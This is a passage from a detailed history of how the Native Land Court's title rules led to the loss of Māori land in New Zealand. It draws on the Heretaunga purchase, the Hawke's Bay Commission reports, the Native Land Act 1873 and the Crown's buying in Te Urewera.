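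Waiting for a hearing was also expensive. The court announced a long list of cases and the day the sitting would begin, but a family might wait weeks for its own case. Nobody could safely leave, because the judge might call the block while they were gone. In 1883 the *New Zealand Herald* observed that people waited weeks and sometimes months, and that they spent more on securing their land than it was worth unless it was of considerable value. While they waited, they lived in tents or behind windbreaks, ate poor food and neglected their crops at home. Storekeepers and liquor sellers gave them credit, which created debts that buyers could later use to get the land. Boast, who rejects much of the traditional case against the court, accepts that the towns where it sat were as chaotic, unhealthy and drunken as the older histories had claimed.

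Wī Pere, a Gisborne chief and politician, gave the best-known account of these expenses to the 1891 commission. He said people had come to the court at Cambridge, in the Waikato, from as far away as Taupō and Rotorua, and that a company had supplied them with food and charged them as much as their land was worth. Both Te Ara entries on costs rely on this testimony, so they count as one piece of evidence, and Te Ara treats Cambridge as an extreme case. Still, these people would have had to pay for their stay even if the survey bill had been small and the judge fair.

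People who won their cases still had costs to pay. Renata Kawepo, a chief of Ngāti Kahungunu in Hawke's Bay, won a series of cases against land speculators. According to Te Ara, he then had to sell much of the land to pay his lawyers and living expenses.

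## What happened when ten people were given title to a community's land?

Even after a hapū won its case and paid its bills, section 23 of the Native Lands Act 1865 allowed at most ten names on the certificate of title. Historians call this limit the ten-owner rule. The court could name a tribe instead on blocks larger than 5,000 acres, but it rarely did.

Suppose sixty people together owned a block of 3,000 acres, too small for a tribal certificate. Section 24 let the court divide the land and issue a certificate for each piece, so the sixty could have had six pieces with ten names on each. But every new boundary meant more surveying, so it was cheaper to put ten people on one certificate and leave fifty off. The judges read section 23 as allowing this if the fifty agreed.

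### What the Crown grant did

The ten then received a Crown grant from the Governor. Under section 48, the grant had the same effect as if the Māori owners had ceded the land to the Queen and she had then granted it to the ten. It barred the rights of everyone it did not name. In this example, fifty people lost any right to the land that a court would enforce. They could keep living there and might still get a share of the rent, but only while the ten, or whoever bought from the ten, allowed it.

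C. W. Richmond, the minister behind the 1858 attempt to end pre-emption, later became a Supreme Court judge and in 1873 chaired an official inquiry into land sales in Hawke's Bay. The *General Report by the Chairman, Mr Justice Richmond* explained that lawyers understood the grant to give each of the ten an undivided share, a fraction of the whole block not tied to any particular piece of ground. Each could sell that share without asking the other nine, and a creditor could have it seized and sold for that person's private debts.

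English law had ways to restrict such sales. Richmond pointed out that the trustees of a family settlement, an arrangement that kept estates together, could sell or lease only if they all agreed. Carpenter begins his evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal with Mr Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, who could not sell his estate away from the next heir because it was entailed, or legally reserved for a distant male relative. A Māori grantee, by contrast, could sell a tenth of the hapū's land to pay a storekeeper.

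### Trustees or owners?

Historians disagree about whether Parliament meant this to happen. According to Te Ara's *The Native Land Court in practice*, the ten may have been intended as trustees for the other owners, but they became the legal owners. Carpenter argues more firmly that politicians assumed the ten would act as trustees. Trusts were so common among propertied Victorians that some people believed they covered a tenth of all property in Great Britain, and nothing in the Act stopped grantees from signing a deed declaring themselves trustees for their hapū. On this view, Parliament relied on chiefs to look after their people and learned from experience that this was not enough.

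Riseborough and Hutton emphasise that the people named on a certificate became absolute owners with a fully negotiable title, which weakened the mutual obligations between chiefs and their people.

The Māori owners clearly thought they were choosing representatives. Richmond found several cases in which communities had expressly named the ten as representatives of, or trustees for, their hapū, and did not intend to give up their own rights. Even some of the judges believed that one grantee could not deal with a share alone, so not all of them understood that they were making the ten absolute owners.

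But the judges did choose to issue certificates that they knew left owners out. The standard certificate called the people it named the "owners according to native custom". Richmond argued that this had to be false when there were other owners, because either custom still governed the land and the ten were not its only owners, or the court had ended everyone else's rights and the ten did not own the whole block by custom. The court also had no proper procedure for checking whether the others had agreed to give up their rights or had only agreed on who should speak for them.

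Many people in 1865 plausibly expected the owners named in a grant to act as trustees for their community. That expectation is weaker as a defence of the Act, because Parliament had barred the claims of everyone not named and had not required the named owners to act as trustees.

### Section 17 and the missing owners

Parliament tried to repair the ten-owner rule with section 17 of the Native Lands Act 1867, which required the court to identify and record all the owners, even if only ten names went on the front of the certificate. Carpenter explains that this record would, in theory, have put any buyer on notice that the other owners existed. Land with more than ten recorded owners stayed under a form of collective control until the court partitioned it (divided it into separately owned pieces) among ten people or fewer. The Horowhenua certificate of 1873, with Keepa's name on the front and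 106 others on the back, followed this pattern.

The amendment came too late for many communities. By Fenton's count, the court ordered titles to 1,220,477 acres between November 1865 and June 1867, before section 17 existed.

Judges did not always use section 17 afterwards either. In one Hawke's Bay case, Richmond found that the court had accepted proof of more than ten owners but still certified only ten, without giving the rest the section's protection. One woman who was left out probably had only a small interest in the land, but the certificate gave other people the power to defraud her of it. The case supports historians' frequent description of section 17 as a remedy that judges largely ignored, but one case cannot show how often they ignored it.

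Carpenter notes some suggestion that politicians considered imposing formal trusts in 1867. He thinks this would have drawn Māori into English trust litigation, and that chiefs would have resented being sued by members of their own tribe. They might have, but without a trust those members had no claim to bring. In 1869 two of the ten owners of the Heretaunga block signed trust deeds for their hapū, but the deeds gave very little protection.

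### How Heretaunga got its ten owners

The Heretaunga block lay on the plain of the Ngaruroro River in Hawke's Bay, and its nearest point was about ten miles from the port of Napier. Knowledge Bank's *Heretaunga land deal fair?* (1988), a newspaper article in a local history archive, gives its surveyed area as 19,385 acres. Thomas Tanner, a settler, leased most of it from its Māori owners in 1864 for £600 a year, although such leases had no legal force. His partners later included the politician J. D. Ormond and the missionary Samuel Williams. According to Knowledge Bank's *Treaty must have seemed like salvation* (1990), people called the group the Twelve Apostles because a survey had divided the land into twelve strips.

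Tanner could not get a legal lease until the owners had legal title. Karaitiana Takamoana, a leading chief, was willing to go to court but wanted to be the only grantee. Tanner urged him to accept the full ten because so many people had interests in the land. Karaitiana said he would refuse if the other names gave anyone else authority over the block, and he asked the judge whether they would. By Tanner's account, the judge replied that "one grantee could not sell without the consent of the remainder". Karaitiana then dropped his objection.

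About a hundred people went outside to choose the names. Henare Tomoana, Karaitiana's half-brother, was one of those they picked. "I was to look after my hapu", he said later. He listed sixteen hapū with interests in the block, so some of the ten had to represent more than one. The block was nearly four times the minimum size for a tribal certificate, but in December 1866 the court ordered a certificate for the ten instead. The Crown grant followed in April 1867.

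Later that month Tanner's group obtained a 21-year lease at £1,250 a year, rising to £1,750 after ten years. For a short time the arrangement seemed to suit everyone. The owners still had the land and now earned nearly 40 per cent more than under the old rent, which had already risen from £600 to £900 a year.

### Store credit

Storekeepers in Hawke's Bay readily gave credit to chiefs who were named on Crown grants, supplying building materials and fencing wire as well as cigars, brandy and suits. In 1867 G. S. Cooper, a government official quoted in Te Ara, reported that chiefs could get credit "to an extent almost incredible". He wrote that they had begun to sell land in every direction because they saw no other way to repay it.

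Under custom, a chief could not settle a debt by handing over his hapū's land on his own authority. After the grant, he held a share that a lender could accept as security and enforce a claim against in court. A storekeeper who wanted land, or knew someone who did, therefore had a reason to let a chief's bill grow.

The first Heretaunga share to change hands belonged to Te Waaka Kawatini, an elderly chief who by his own account was seldom sober at the time. In late 1868 he signed over his interests in Heretaunga and several other blocks to a butcher named Parker, in return for past advances and £360 a year for life. Parker then told Tanner to pay him Te Waaka's part of the rent. Tanner laughed, because he believed what the judge had said about needing everyone's consent. His lawyer, J. N. Wilson, was less sure, and sued in Te Waaka's name to cancel the deed.

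Parker offered to give up his claim if somebody repaid his advances. Tanner proposed that Te Waaka end the suit, take back his other lands and sell the Heretaunga share to Tanner's group for £1,000. Wilson refused to stop the suit and told the Supreme Court that Te Waaka's hapū and Karaitiana had also wanted it, and that Te Waaka could not manage his own affairs. The judge allowed Te Waaka to end it anyway. Te Waaka had hoped for cash, but the buyers paid £1,018 5s 6d to his creditors, and he also had to pay the costs of the lawsuit.

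### Buying the other shares

A second grantee, Apera Pahoro, also drank heavily. A rival buyer's agent took him to a public house to discuss a sale, but both men got too drunk to do business. Alarmed, Tanner had Wilson draw up deeds in which Pahoro and another grantee, Paramena Oneone, declared they held their shares in trust for their hapū. Carpenter says this protection had been available all along. But Pahoro kept trying to sell, and Wilson advised that the deeds might not stop a determined buyer. In July 1869 Tanner's group took a conveyance of Pahoro's share for themselves, agreeing not to act on it until Karaitiana and Henare consented to a sale.

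The third share belonged to Tareha Te Moananui, a senior chief and member of Parliament, who owed money to two Napier storekeepers, Maney and Peacock. In 1869 they followed him to Wellington, where he was attending Parliament, and took an interpreter. Tanner went too, to buy the share if Tareha agreed to sell. Two of Tanner's partners, Ormond and Williams, advised him against dealing with Tareha there. Tareha sold for £1,500, all of which was to go to the storekeepers. At home he could have consulted his advisers, but in Wellington, he told the commission, "I was alone". He called the purchase a *kōhuru*, or murder. However, Tanner held back nearly £1,000 until Tareha's people had confirmed the sale in writing.

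Each sale made it harder for the other grantees to hold out. Tanner's group did not want strangers as co-owners of the land it was leasing, so it had to buy any share that came up for sale before a competitor did. The remaining owners could refuse to sell only while they could pay their own debts.

Henare owed more than £4,000. In August 1869, as he set out to fight for the government near Taupō, a storekeeper named Sutton served him with a writ for £900. Riseborough and Hutton observe that the court's early harm was mostly to tribes allied with the government. Karaitiana owed less, but in late November Sutton and another creditor served him with writs when he tried to leave for Auckland, and he turned back.

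On 6 December, after three days of negotiations at Pakowhai, where Karaitiana lived, Henare and Karaitiana signed a contract to sell the block for £13,500. That price covered the shares already bought and a £1,500 mortgage on the block. Before signing, Karaitiana picked up the pen, threw it down and walked out of the room. Tanner's group had promised Henare another £1,500, in yearly payments over ten years, after it became clear that his debts would use up his share of the price. Karaitiana was to get an extra £1,000. Neither promise appeared in the agreed division of the money among the owners.

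### The price and who received it

The buyers eventually paid more than the contract required, because they still needed several signatures. Arihi Te Nahu, for example, negotiated with the help of a settler, Purvis Russell, who told the buyers' interpreter that it was no use offering less than £2,000. The table compares the planned division with the actual payments, to the nearest pound.

| Recipient | Agreed in December 1869 | Paid |
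|---|---|---|
| Henare Tomoana | £2,000 | £3,085 |
| Karaitiana Takamoana | £2,000 | £2,795 |
| Arihi Te Nahu | £1,500 | £2,500 |
| Paramena Oneone and Apera Pahoro | £1,000 | £1,642 |
| Tareha Te Moananui | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Te Waaka Kawatini | £1,000 | £1,048 |
| Noa Huke | £1,000 | £1,013 |
| Successor of Matiaha, who had died | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Manaena Tini | £1,000 | £799 |
| Mortgage on the block | £1,500 | £1,500 |
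| Yearly payments to Karaitiana, Henare and Manaena | None | £2,434 |
| Duty and interpreters | None | About £2,000 |
| Total | £13,500 | £21,315 |

The buyers got between 16,000 and 17,000 acres. The owners kept a reserve of about 1,600 acres, and the deed left out about 1,000 acres of shingle riverbed. Excluding the duty and interpreters' fees, the price was about 23 shillings an acre. The Crown had paid the chief Te Hapuku and his people little more than fourpence an acre for 279,000 neighbouring acres.

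It is hard to call the price absurdly low. It was about fifteen times the annual rent of £1,250, although that rent was due to rise by 40 per cent in 1877. The new owners later borrowed more than the purchase price against the land, but Richmond warned against making too much of this, since lenders also relied on a borrower's reputation and expected the money to be spent on improvements. Still, the Māori owners had sold while two of their leaders faced writs, and much of what they received went straight to storekeepers. Members of the sixteen hapū who were not grantees had no legal right to any of the money.

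### The Hawke's Bay Commission

Other sales in the province had caused similar anger, and many Māori there joined the repudiation movement, a campaign to undo the deals. Parliament set up the Hawke's Bay Native Lands Alienation Commission in 1872. It had two Māori members, Wiremu Hikairo and Te Wheoro, and two Pākehā (European) members, Richmond and Frederick Maning. Maning was a judge of the Native Land Court.

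The commission could investigate and report but could not cancel a sale. It received 301 complaints within its remit. It sat in Napier from February to April 1873, when Richmond had to return to his other duties, and dealt with 81 complaints, grouped into 34 cases. The NZ Herald reprints part of the Heretaunga complaint, in which Karaitiana alleged "unfair pressure" and said that several grantees had been most unwilling to sell the most valuable block in the province.

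Many of the Māori sellers complained that part of the price of their land had gone to pay off liquor debts. The commission's accountant found that wine and spirits made up 39 per cent of the £948 on Te Waaka's account with Maney, who also kept a hotel. Richmond thought this was among the worst examples. The chief Paora Torotoro's account with Maney was 34 per cent liquor, but his account with Sutton, a general storekeeper, was less than 9 per cent. Richmond and Maning refused to treat liquor debts as a reason to cancel a sale, because they thought the buyer of illegal liquor was at fault as well as the seller.

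They were equally firm about debt. Until recently, English law had allowed a creditor to have a debtor jailed as well as take his property, so a writ could be a threat of jail. Richmond held that threatening to use a legal right was not improper pressure, because the debtor could always end the pressure by paying. This was an orthodox view, but a chief with little cash could often pay only by selling the community's land.

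Richmond concluded that nothing the commission had heard about fraud should, in good conscience, invalidate a purchase. He and Maning thought settlers and dealers had on the whole treated Māori fairly. This finding deserves only moderate weight. The accountant could check whether the storekeepers had copied their entries correctly, but the commission had little success in checking whether they had delivered the goods. Richmond also treated the number of accusations as a reason to doubt them, and wrote that on such questions Māori belonged to an age "prior to morality".

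Richmond also judged the sales by a looser standard than an English court of equity might have used, and he conceded that some of them might have broken its stricter rules. The sellers had no lawyers, which he said would be a very serious objection to a sale in England. The buyers had promised the Heretaunga interpreters, who were supposed to explain the deeds to the sellers, a lump sum if the purchase succeeded. The same interpreter might tell a chief who hoped to avoid selling that the government had refused him a loan, and the next day serve him with the buyer's writ. Richmond thought the interpreters were upright men in a false position.

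### What Richmond blamed instead

Richmond accepted that Māori had real grievances and traced them to the Native Lands Acts and the court's procedure. He compared a tribe to a faggot, or bundle of sticks, held together by a band. He said the court had "snapped the faggot-band" and left the sticks "to be broken one by one".

He did not think every sale under the ten-owner rule was unjust. He saw nothing to complain of when a tribe had openly elected leading chiefs who then sold as a body, as at Papakura. He also objected to grantees attacking a system they had benefited from. In Hawke's Bay, 558 of the 3,773 Māori were named on grants that allowed sale, about one person in seven or, by his estimate, perhaps one adult in four.

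Māori custom sometimes still influenced sales of land held under legal title. At the Pahou block, some grantees signed the deed of sale and received nothing, while Tareha, a chief who was not a grantee, took a considerable sum because his influence had secured the signatures. Both the owners and the buyers had acted as though he still had authority over the land. A buyer could therefore use a chief's customary authority to obtain signatures and then hold the land under English law. Richmond told the unpaid grantees to look to their chief for the money.

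Richmond recommended that the court separate the question of who owned land from the question of whether it could be sold. Officials had confused the two at Waitara, and the 1865 Act had combined them again. Under his proposal, the court would first certify who owned the land, in the name of a tribe or hapū if appropriate, without giving anybody the power to sell. A Crown title would follow only after the court had explained the consequences to all the owners and certified that they had given up their rights. He also proposed that a unanimous community could elect trustees with limited powers to sell or lease.

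### Hikairo's answer

The commissioners could not agree on a single general report. Richmond said he had not pressed his Māori colleagues to endorse views that were possible only from a European standpoint. Hikairo's general report, published in *Reports by Mr. Commissioner Hikairo and Mr. Commissioner Wheoro*, put much more of the blame on the settlers.

He pointed out that the Native Lands Act applied throughout the colony, but that buyers outside Hawke's Bay used it differently. They called all the grantees together, had an interpreter explain the terms, and paid the money in front of everyone. If some owners refused, the parties divided the land between the sellers and the rest. In Hawke's Bay, storekeepers gave credit first and asked for land later. Buyers approached grantees separately, on the road, in public houses, in their bedrooms and when they were ill, and kept pressing them until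 they agreed.

Hikairo believed that the settlers had planned this before the Act existed. They already held much of the land on informal leases, and he thought they had kept the large blocks undivided because partition might disturb those leases. The evidence from Heretaunga fits only part of his theory. Tanner did want the block kept whole, but he also tried to stop Pahoro from selling, and he seems to have been surprised to learn that a single grantee could sell. The buyers seem to have been competing to use an opening they had found in the law, rather than carrying out a plan. Hikairo's comparison between districts is stronger, because it shows that the ten-owner rule permitted this way of buying land but did not require it. He accepted that the Act had also done harm, because careful owners gained nothing from their care under it.

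Hikairo and Richmond also disagreed about how serious the damage was. Richmond thought that Hawke's Bay Māori probably still had ample land, counting some 220,000 acres that nobody could sell and about 106,000 that had not been through the court. Hikairo wrote that they were in great distress for want of land. Richmond's figures help to explain the difference. One community, at Pōrangahau, held about 100,000 of the 106,000 acres, so an average for the province was a poor guide to how much land the people of Heretaunga had left.

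Parliament was already debating a new Native Lands Bill when the reports arrived. Later in 1873 it abolished the ten-owner rule and required the court to list every owner of a block.

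## How did purchase share by share work after 1873?

The Native Land Act 1873, which came into force on 1 January 1874, put every owner's name on the title. A buyer could still get a community's land without the community's agreement by collecting owners' signatures one at a time and then having the court cut the sellers' part out of the block.

Donald McLean, the Native Minister, was mainly responsible for the Act, and Te Ara reports that he expected it to help Māori keep their land. The preamble gave two conflicting aims. Parliament wanted both to make it cheaper and easier for Māori to transfer "surplus land" and to assure them of enough land to live on.

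### The memorial of ownership

After 1873, the court entered a memorial of ownership in its rolls instead of issuing a certificate to ten people. The memorial had a plan of the block and the name and hapū of every owner, including children. The court worked out the size of each person's share only if a majority of the owners asked it to.

Much of the Act seems to answer the complaints from Hawke's Bay. Applicants had to name all the tribes, hapū or people with an interest in the land, and the judge had to check that the apparent owners wanted a hearing before he called for a survey. A creditor who won a lawsuit against an owner could no longer take that owner's share, and a mortgage lender could not foreclose. Owners had to sign any deed in front of a judge or magistrate, who had to be satisfied that they understood it.

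Every memorial issued under the 1873 Act carried a condition that the owners could not sell the land and could lease it for no more than 21 years. But the next section of the Act allowed a sale if all the owners agreed. Before approving a sale, the court had to find the deal fair, confirm that the buyer had paid in full, and explain to the owners that they would have no further claim on the land. Officials also had to reserve at least 50 acres for each man, woman and child in a district. The owners could not sell, lease or mortgage this reserved land without the government's consent. Fenton, the chief judge, thought the Act was meant "to do celestial justice". Boast records that he believed such justice was impossible in this wicked world.

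It was unclear what kind of title the people listed on a memorial held, but the evidence suggests they still held the land by custom. The standard form described them as "owners according to Native custom". If there were ten or fewer of them, they could ask the court to exchange their customary title for an English freehold, which they would not have needed if they already had one. When a whole block was sold, the court declared it freehold for the buyer, and the customary title ended only at that point.

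But another section gave the listed owners the "legal estate", the English lawyers' term for formal ownership. A fixed list was also a strange way to record custom, because rights that had come from descent and use now depended on a person's name being on the list when the judge signed it, or on a later court order passing on a dead owner's interest.

Te Ara describes the listed owners as tenants in common, the English term for co-owners who could each sell an undivided share, as the ten grantees before them could. The Act used that term only for holders of Crown grants, and it gave no owner on a memorial the power to sell alone. Te Ara's description fits the way buyers came to treat the shares better than it fits the wording of the Act.

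### Everyone listed, nobody in charge

Carpenter (2019), in *Summary of Evidence*, calls the 1865 form of title a "trust" title and the 1873 form a "democratic" one. "Democratic" is right about membership, since everyone belonged, but less apt for how the owners made decisions, because the Act did not provide for a meeting, committee or vote that could bind the minority to keep the land. The closest provision let the owners of a leased block have at least four people appointed to collect the rent and share it out. They had none of the powers of the elected trustees that Richmond had proposed.

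The Crown has since conceded that before 1894 the land laws offered no effective title under which Taihape Māori could control their land collectively, and that this breached the Treaty. The concession appears in Crown Law's *Crown Closing Submissions in Relation to Issue 3* (2021), filed in the Waitangi Tribunal's inquiry into the Taihape district of the central North Island. It carries more weight than the same claim would from the claimants, because the Crown was defending its own record.

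Requiring every owner to agree did not make up for the lack of a decision-making body. A block might have three hundred owners, and at any time some of them would be dead, under age, away from home or opposed. A farmer who leased such a block could not register the lease until every owner had agreed, so he risked spending money on fences and grass without a secure right to the land. By one estimate from later in the century, fewer than one in ten leases held by Europeans under the Act were complete.

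The owners therefore found it very hard to do anything with the land together, and an individual owner could do little with her share except sell it. She could not lease it, and lenders had little reason to lend on it because they could not foreclose. She could not fence off her part because no particular piece of ground was hers. But she could take money from a buyer who was prepared to wait for a partition.

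### The buyer's method

Suppose 100 people with equal shares own a block of 5,000 acres, and a buyer wants it.

Buyers began by paying advances, often before the court had settled who the owners were. The Act made nearly every contract about the land void until the court had declared it freehold, so buyers could not sue anyone who changed their mind. But when the court approved a sale, it could let the buyer deduct any deposit already paid to the owners from the price. This gave anyone who had taken a deposit and spent it a reason to want the sale to go through.

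Once the owners were listed, the buyer's agent visited them one by one and collected their signatures on a deed of transfer. These signatures had little legal force at first. In *Seymour v Macdonald*, the Court of Appeal held that the Act absolutely prohibited a sale unless all the owners agreed, and that a transfer without their agreement had no effect. Buyers presumably offered less because of the risk that a sale would fail.

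When sixty of the hundred owners have signed, the parties go back to court. Under section 65 of the Act, if only some owners wanted to sell and a majority wanted the land divided, the court could partition the block between the two groups in proportion to their interests. The sixty sellers get 3,000 acres and the other forty owners get 2,000.

The court now has a 3,000-acre block whose owners all want to sell. This meets the requirement that everyone agree, so the judge can approve the sale, declare the land freehold and recommend a Crown grant to the buyer. Section 49 had seemed to let each owner veto the sale of the block. In practice, each owner could only keep their own share of the land out of the sale, and had no say over who the neighbours would be.

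The forty owners who refused to sell now have a new memorial for their 2,000 acres, on the same terms as the old one, and the buyer can start collecting signatures again. If the owners want to divide that land further among themselves, they must pay for it under the Act.

McLean seems to have wanted to divide tribal land into holdings for hapū or families first, and to let buyers in only once each block had a manageable number of owners. According to testimony some years later, the government never encouraged partition as he had intended, and purchasers under the Act bought up individual shares until they had a majority.

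Lawmakers gradually accepted share-by-share purchase. In 1884 Richmond, back on the bench, heard *In re Native Lands Act 1873 and In re Kotarepaia Block* in the Wellington High Court. The case concerned the effect of a transfer that a majority of the owners had signed before partition, and the buyer's rights afterwards. Two years later, the *Native Land Court Act 1886* defined "purchasers" as people to whom the court might award a parcel when it partitioned a block. By then, the court routinely divided off land for buyers.

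### The Crown as buyer and lawmaker

The Crown kept buying Māori land after it gave up pre-emption. Te Ara describes it as the dominant acquirer of Māori land, by purchase or otherwise, even after the Acts of 1862 and 1865. By 1873 settlement in the North Island was lagging behind the South, and the government wanted to speed it up without the disorder of private buying. It went back to dealing directly with Māori owners, now using much the same methods as private purchasers but with some advantages they lacked.

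Government agents had paid advances to people who owned land, or claimed to, without completing the purchases. Section 107 of the 1873 Act let the court settle these unfinished deals. It could order the parties to complete the purchase, divide the land between them, make the Māori recipients repay the money, or declare that the Crown already owned all or part of the block. A private buyer's contract in the same position was generally void. Another section made a notice in the government's own *Gazette* conclusive proof that customary title to a piece of land had ended.

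The Crown could also shut out other buyers. In the Taihape district, it bought on a large scale in the Awarua and Motukawa blocks, which together covered 300,000 acres and were the main places where Taihape Māori lived. The North Island Main Trunk Railway was to run through the area, and Crown Law acknowledges that Parliament passed laws imposing "monopoly conditions" there. The court had settled the titles in 1886. Local chiefs made representations to the government in 1892 and 1895, and between 1896 and 1899 the Crown had its interests partitioned out.

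As under pre-emption, the owners had little power to bargain, and one who needed cash had to take the Crown's offer or do without.

The Crown's purchases could also keep the remaining owners from organising. In 1894 Parliament allowed Māori owners to incorporate, or form a single legal body to manage their land, but only where the Crown had not acquired a right or interest in that land. The people of Awarua and Motukawa therefore had to wait until the Crown had finished buying, by which time they had much less land to manage.

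Restrictions on sale had a similar weakness. Owners could sell reserves created under the 1873 Act only if the Governor, acting with his ministers, agreed, so a government that wanted to buy reserved land could lift the restriction itself. If a statute imposed the restriction, ministers could ask Parliament to change the statute.

Buying from individuals was sometimes a deliberate way to get around a community's refusal to sell. Ward's report to the Waitangi Tribunal quotes a memorandum sent to the Native Minister in March 1921. It said that the Māori owners were "keenly averse to selling" and that buying through meetings of owners was impossible, so "individual purchase had to be adopted".

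### Why owners might sell land they wanted to keep

A sale under this system did not prove that the owners preferred the money to the land. Imagine ten people who each own one share of a block. If they all keep it, each share is worth £10 to its owner. If nine sell, the remaining owner's share is worth only £6 to her, because she has to pay towards a partition and may end up with poorer land. If a buyer offers £7 a share, an owner who expects the others to sell does better by selling too, even though all ten would be better off keeping the block.

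| | The others hold | The others sell |
|---|---|---|
| She holds | £10 | £6 |
| She sells | £7 | £7 |

If she expects the others to hold, she should hold too, since £10 is better than £7. If she expects them to sell, she should sell, since £7 is better than £6. All ten are in the same position, so they could keep the block, worth £100 to them in total, or sell it for £70 because each fears being left behind. Selling would leave all of them worse off, even though nobody had lied to them or forced them.

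If *p* is the chance that all nine other owners hold, her share is worth 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 4*p*, pounds if she keeps it. Keeping it is therefore better than selling for £7 only if *p* is above one quarter. If the others decide independently, and even one sale reduces her share to £6, she has to be about 86 per cent sure that each of them will hold. With 99 co-owners, she has to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each. Owners in larger communities are less likely to be this confident.

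The 1873 Act protected owners a little more than this version of the example does, because section 65 required a majority to want the division, so one owner alone could not bring about a partition under it. But an owner still had to guess whether the buyer already had nearly enough signatures, and the buyer's agent was the person most likely to know.

A binding vote would solve the problem, since all ten owners would vote to keep the land and nobody would have to guess what the others would do. A promise to one another not to sell would be much weaker. The Act voided almost any "contract or promise affecting Native land" before the land became freehold, and on its wording this would have included such a promise.

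Debt changes the result even when the owners trust each other. Suppose one of the ten owes money to a storekeeper, who will take her plough and horses if she cannot pay now, and that losing them would cost her £4. The 1873 Act protects her share of the land from him but not her other property. Keeping her share is now worth only £6 to her if everyone else holds, so she sells for £7. If six of the ten are in this position, they are a majority and can get a partition. The four with no debts then have to choose between keeping shares worth £6 each and selling for £7 each, so they sell too, although each loses £3 compared with keeping the land together.

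A buyer who understood this would approach the owners in debt first, and could put more owners in debt by advancing them money. But some Māori owners did want to sell, and all ten could have sold happily if the buyer had offered £12. In any actual purchase, it is hard to tell whether the owners sold willingly or under pressure.

### Te Urewera

Te Urewera, the rugged homeland of Tūhoe and neighbouring peoples, lies inland from the Bay of Plenty. It is a good test because Parliament had passed a special law to stop individual sales there. The New Zealand House of Representatives' *Urewera Lands Consolidation Scheme (Report on Proposed)* (1921), a report to two ministers, explains that before 1896 the Native Land Acts did not operate in the district and custom still governed the land. But people there were quarrelling over land claims, and some wanted a tribunal to settle them.

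The Premier, Richard Seddon, toured the district with James Carroll and then negotiated with its leaders in Wellington. These talks led to the Urewera District Native Reserve Act 1896, which covered about 656,000 acres. Seven commissioners, five of them local Māori, would determine ownership by custom, and the government would pay for the sketch plans. Each block would have a committee, and the block committees would choose a General Committee to deal with outsiders. Only the General Committee could sell land, and only to the Crown. According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Wai 894*, the Crown believed it was granting real powers of self-government.

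This was much closer to a workable collective title than anything in the 1873 Act, but it described the committees' powers only vaguely and left the government to fill in the details. The commissioners' orders also named the individual owners of each block and fixed their shares, so buyers would have a list of people to buy from if the committee ever lost control.

The commissioners did not start work until 1899, and appeals kept the titles unsettled until 1907. The government did not set up the General Committee until March 1909, thirteen years after the Act. The next year, a large group led by the prophet Rua Kenana asked to sell some land to the Crown, and the committee agreed to purchases in the Waimana valley. Officials got individual owners to sign first and paid them, planning to have the committee confirm the sale after a partition, though they were unsure whether this was legal.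 By March 1912, they had bought 40,795 acres for £31,353, about 15 shillings an acre.

At the end of 1914, the government's Native Land Purchase Board decided to buy directly from individuals without consulting the General Committee. Its purchase officer, W. H. Bowler, began buying in June 1915. In 1916 Parliament declared the past purchases lawful and gave every owner the power to sell, but only to the Crown. It worded the law as if owners had always had this power, which removed both the committee's control and any legal challenge to the earlier purchases.

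| Period | Acres bought |
|---|---|
| June 1910 to March 1912 | 40,795 |
| June 1915 to March 1916 | 84,770 |
| Year to March 1917 | 56,741 |
| Year to March 1918 | 64,303 |
| Year to March 1919 | 42,672 |
| Year to March 1920 | 29,996 |
| Year to March 1921 | 9,404 |
| April to July 1921 | 16,394 |
| Total | 345,076 |

The Crown had bought shares equivalent to two-thirds of the 518,000 acres in the 44 blocks where it was buying, but it had not managed to buy every share in any block. Bowler went through the district repeatedly, with less and less success.

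These figures only partly fit the example of the ten owners. If fear had been the main cause, each sale should have frightened more people into selling, and purchases should have sped up until nobody was left. Instead, purchases mostly slowed, which suggests that the people most willing to sell, or most in need of money, sold first and that the rest were determined to keep their shares. Officials reported that people all over the district had been calling for purchases to resume in 1915. The officials worked for the buyer, so their report needs some caution, but the example of Rua Kenana's followers shows that they did not simply invent the wish to sell. The acreage cannot show how many owners sold because they wanted to, how many because they were in debt, and how many because they thought the land was already lost.

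Owners who held out became worse off as others sold. By 1921 the non-sellers in these blocks still had 173,252 acres, but their shares were scattered over many blocks, and there was no practical way under the existing law to bring them together. The government's advisers thought the non-sellers were in a worse position than the Crown. Until the land was divided, families that had refused to sell could not know which ground they would keep.

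The Crown could have asked the Native Land Court for a partition, but its advisers recommended against this, partly because the surveys would be very expensive. They also expected the court to build the non-sellers' sections around the places where Māori lived and farmed, whether or not this suited the Crown's plans for roads and farms. Partition might therefore have protected the non-sellers' homes better than the alternative, a consolidation scheme in which they and the Crown would each exchange scattered shares for compact areas. People in the district had their own reasons to want consolidation and pressed the ministers for it in 1921, but by then the Crown had already bought most of the land they were choosing how to divide.

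The Waitangi Tribunal reported on these events in 2012. It found that the Crown deliberately undermined the autonomy and protections promised in the 1896 Act by aggressively buying thousands of small interests, according to Scoop's *Complete Te Urewera Report Published*. It also found that the Crown breached the Treaty in the way it acquired 75 per cent of the reserve over roughly thirty years after 1896 (Waatea News, 2012). Purchases to July 1921 covered about 53 per cent of the original reserve, so the higher figure must include land the Crown acquired later. The Māori Law Review's *Te Urewera, Part III* (2012) lists the Crown's failure to respect "tribal-level dealings in land" among the broken promises.

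Much of the land became part of Te Urewera National Park, which the government created in 1954. The Crown admitted during the inquiry that it had obtained most of the park land in breach of its obligations. In its later settlement with Tūhoe, it apologised for denying them a self-governing reserve by "subverting" the 1896 Act (Māori Law Review, 2014).

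## Why did the land that remained divide into ever smaller shares?

Shares shrank even when families refused to sell. When an owner died, the Native Land Court usually divided that owner's interest equally among the children, including any who had never lived on the land. This process, called fragmentation, could take a block from ten owners to hundreds without the land itself being subdivided.

### Descent and use under custom

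Māori inherited rights in land through both parents. *He Wahine, He Whenua I Ngaro Ai?* (Walter, 2017) explains that women had rights of their own and kept them when they married. If descent had been the only test, each place would soon have had many claimants, since a child could claim through two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents.

Custom limited the number of people with rights to land through *ahi kā*, the rule that people had to keep occupying or using the land. In a paper written with the legal historian David Williams for the New Zealand Law Commission, Pat Hohepa quotes a 1904 court record from his own people in Hokianga. According to the record, the right to a block belonged to all the descendants of their ancestor Kuiawai who were "living on this Block".

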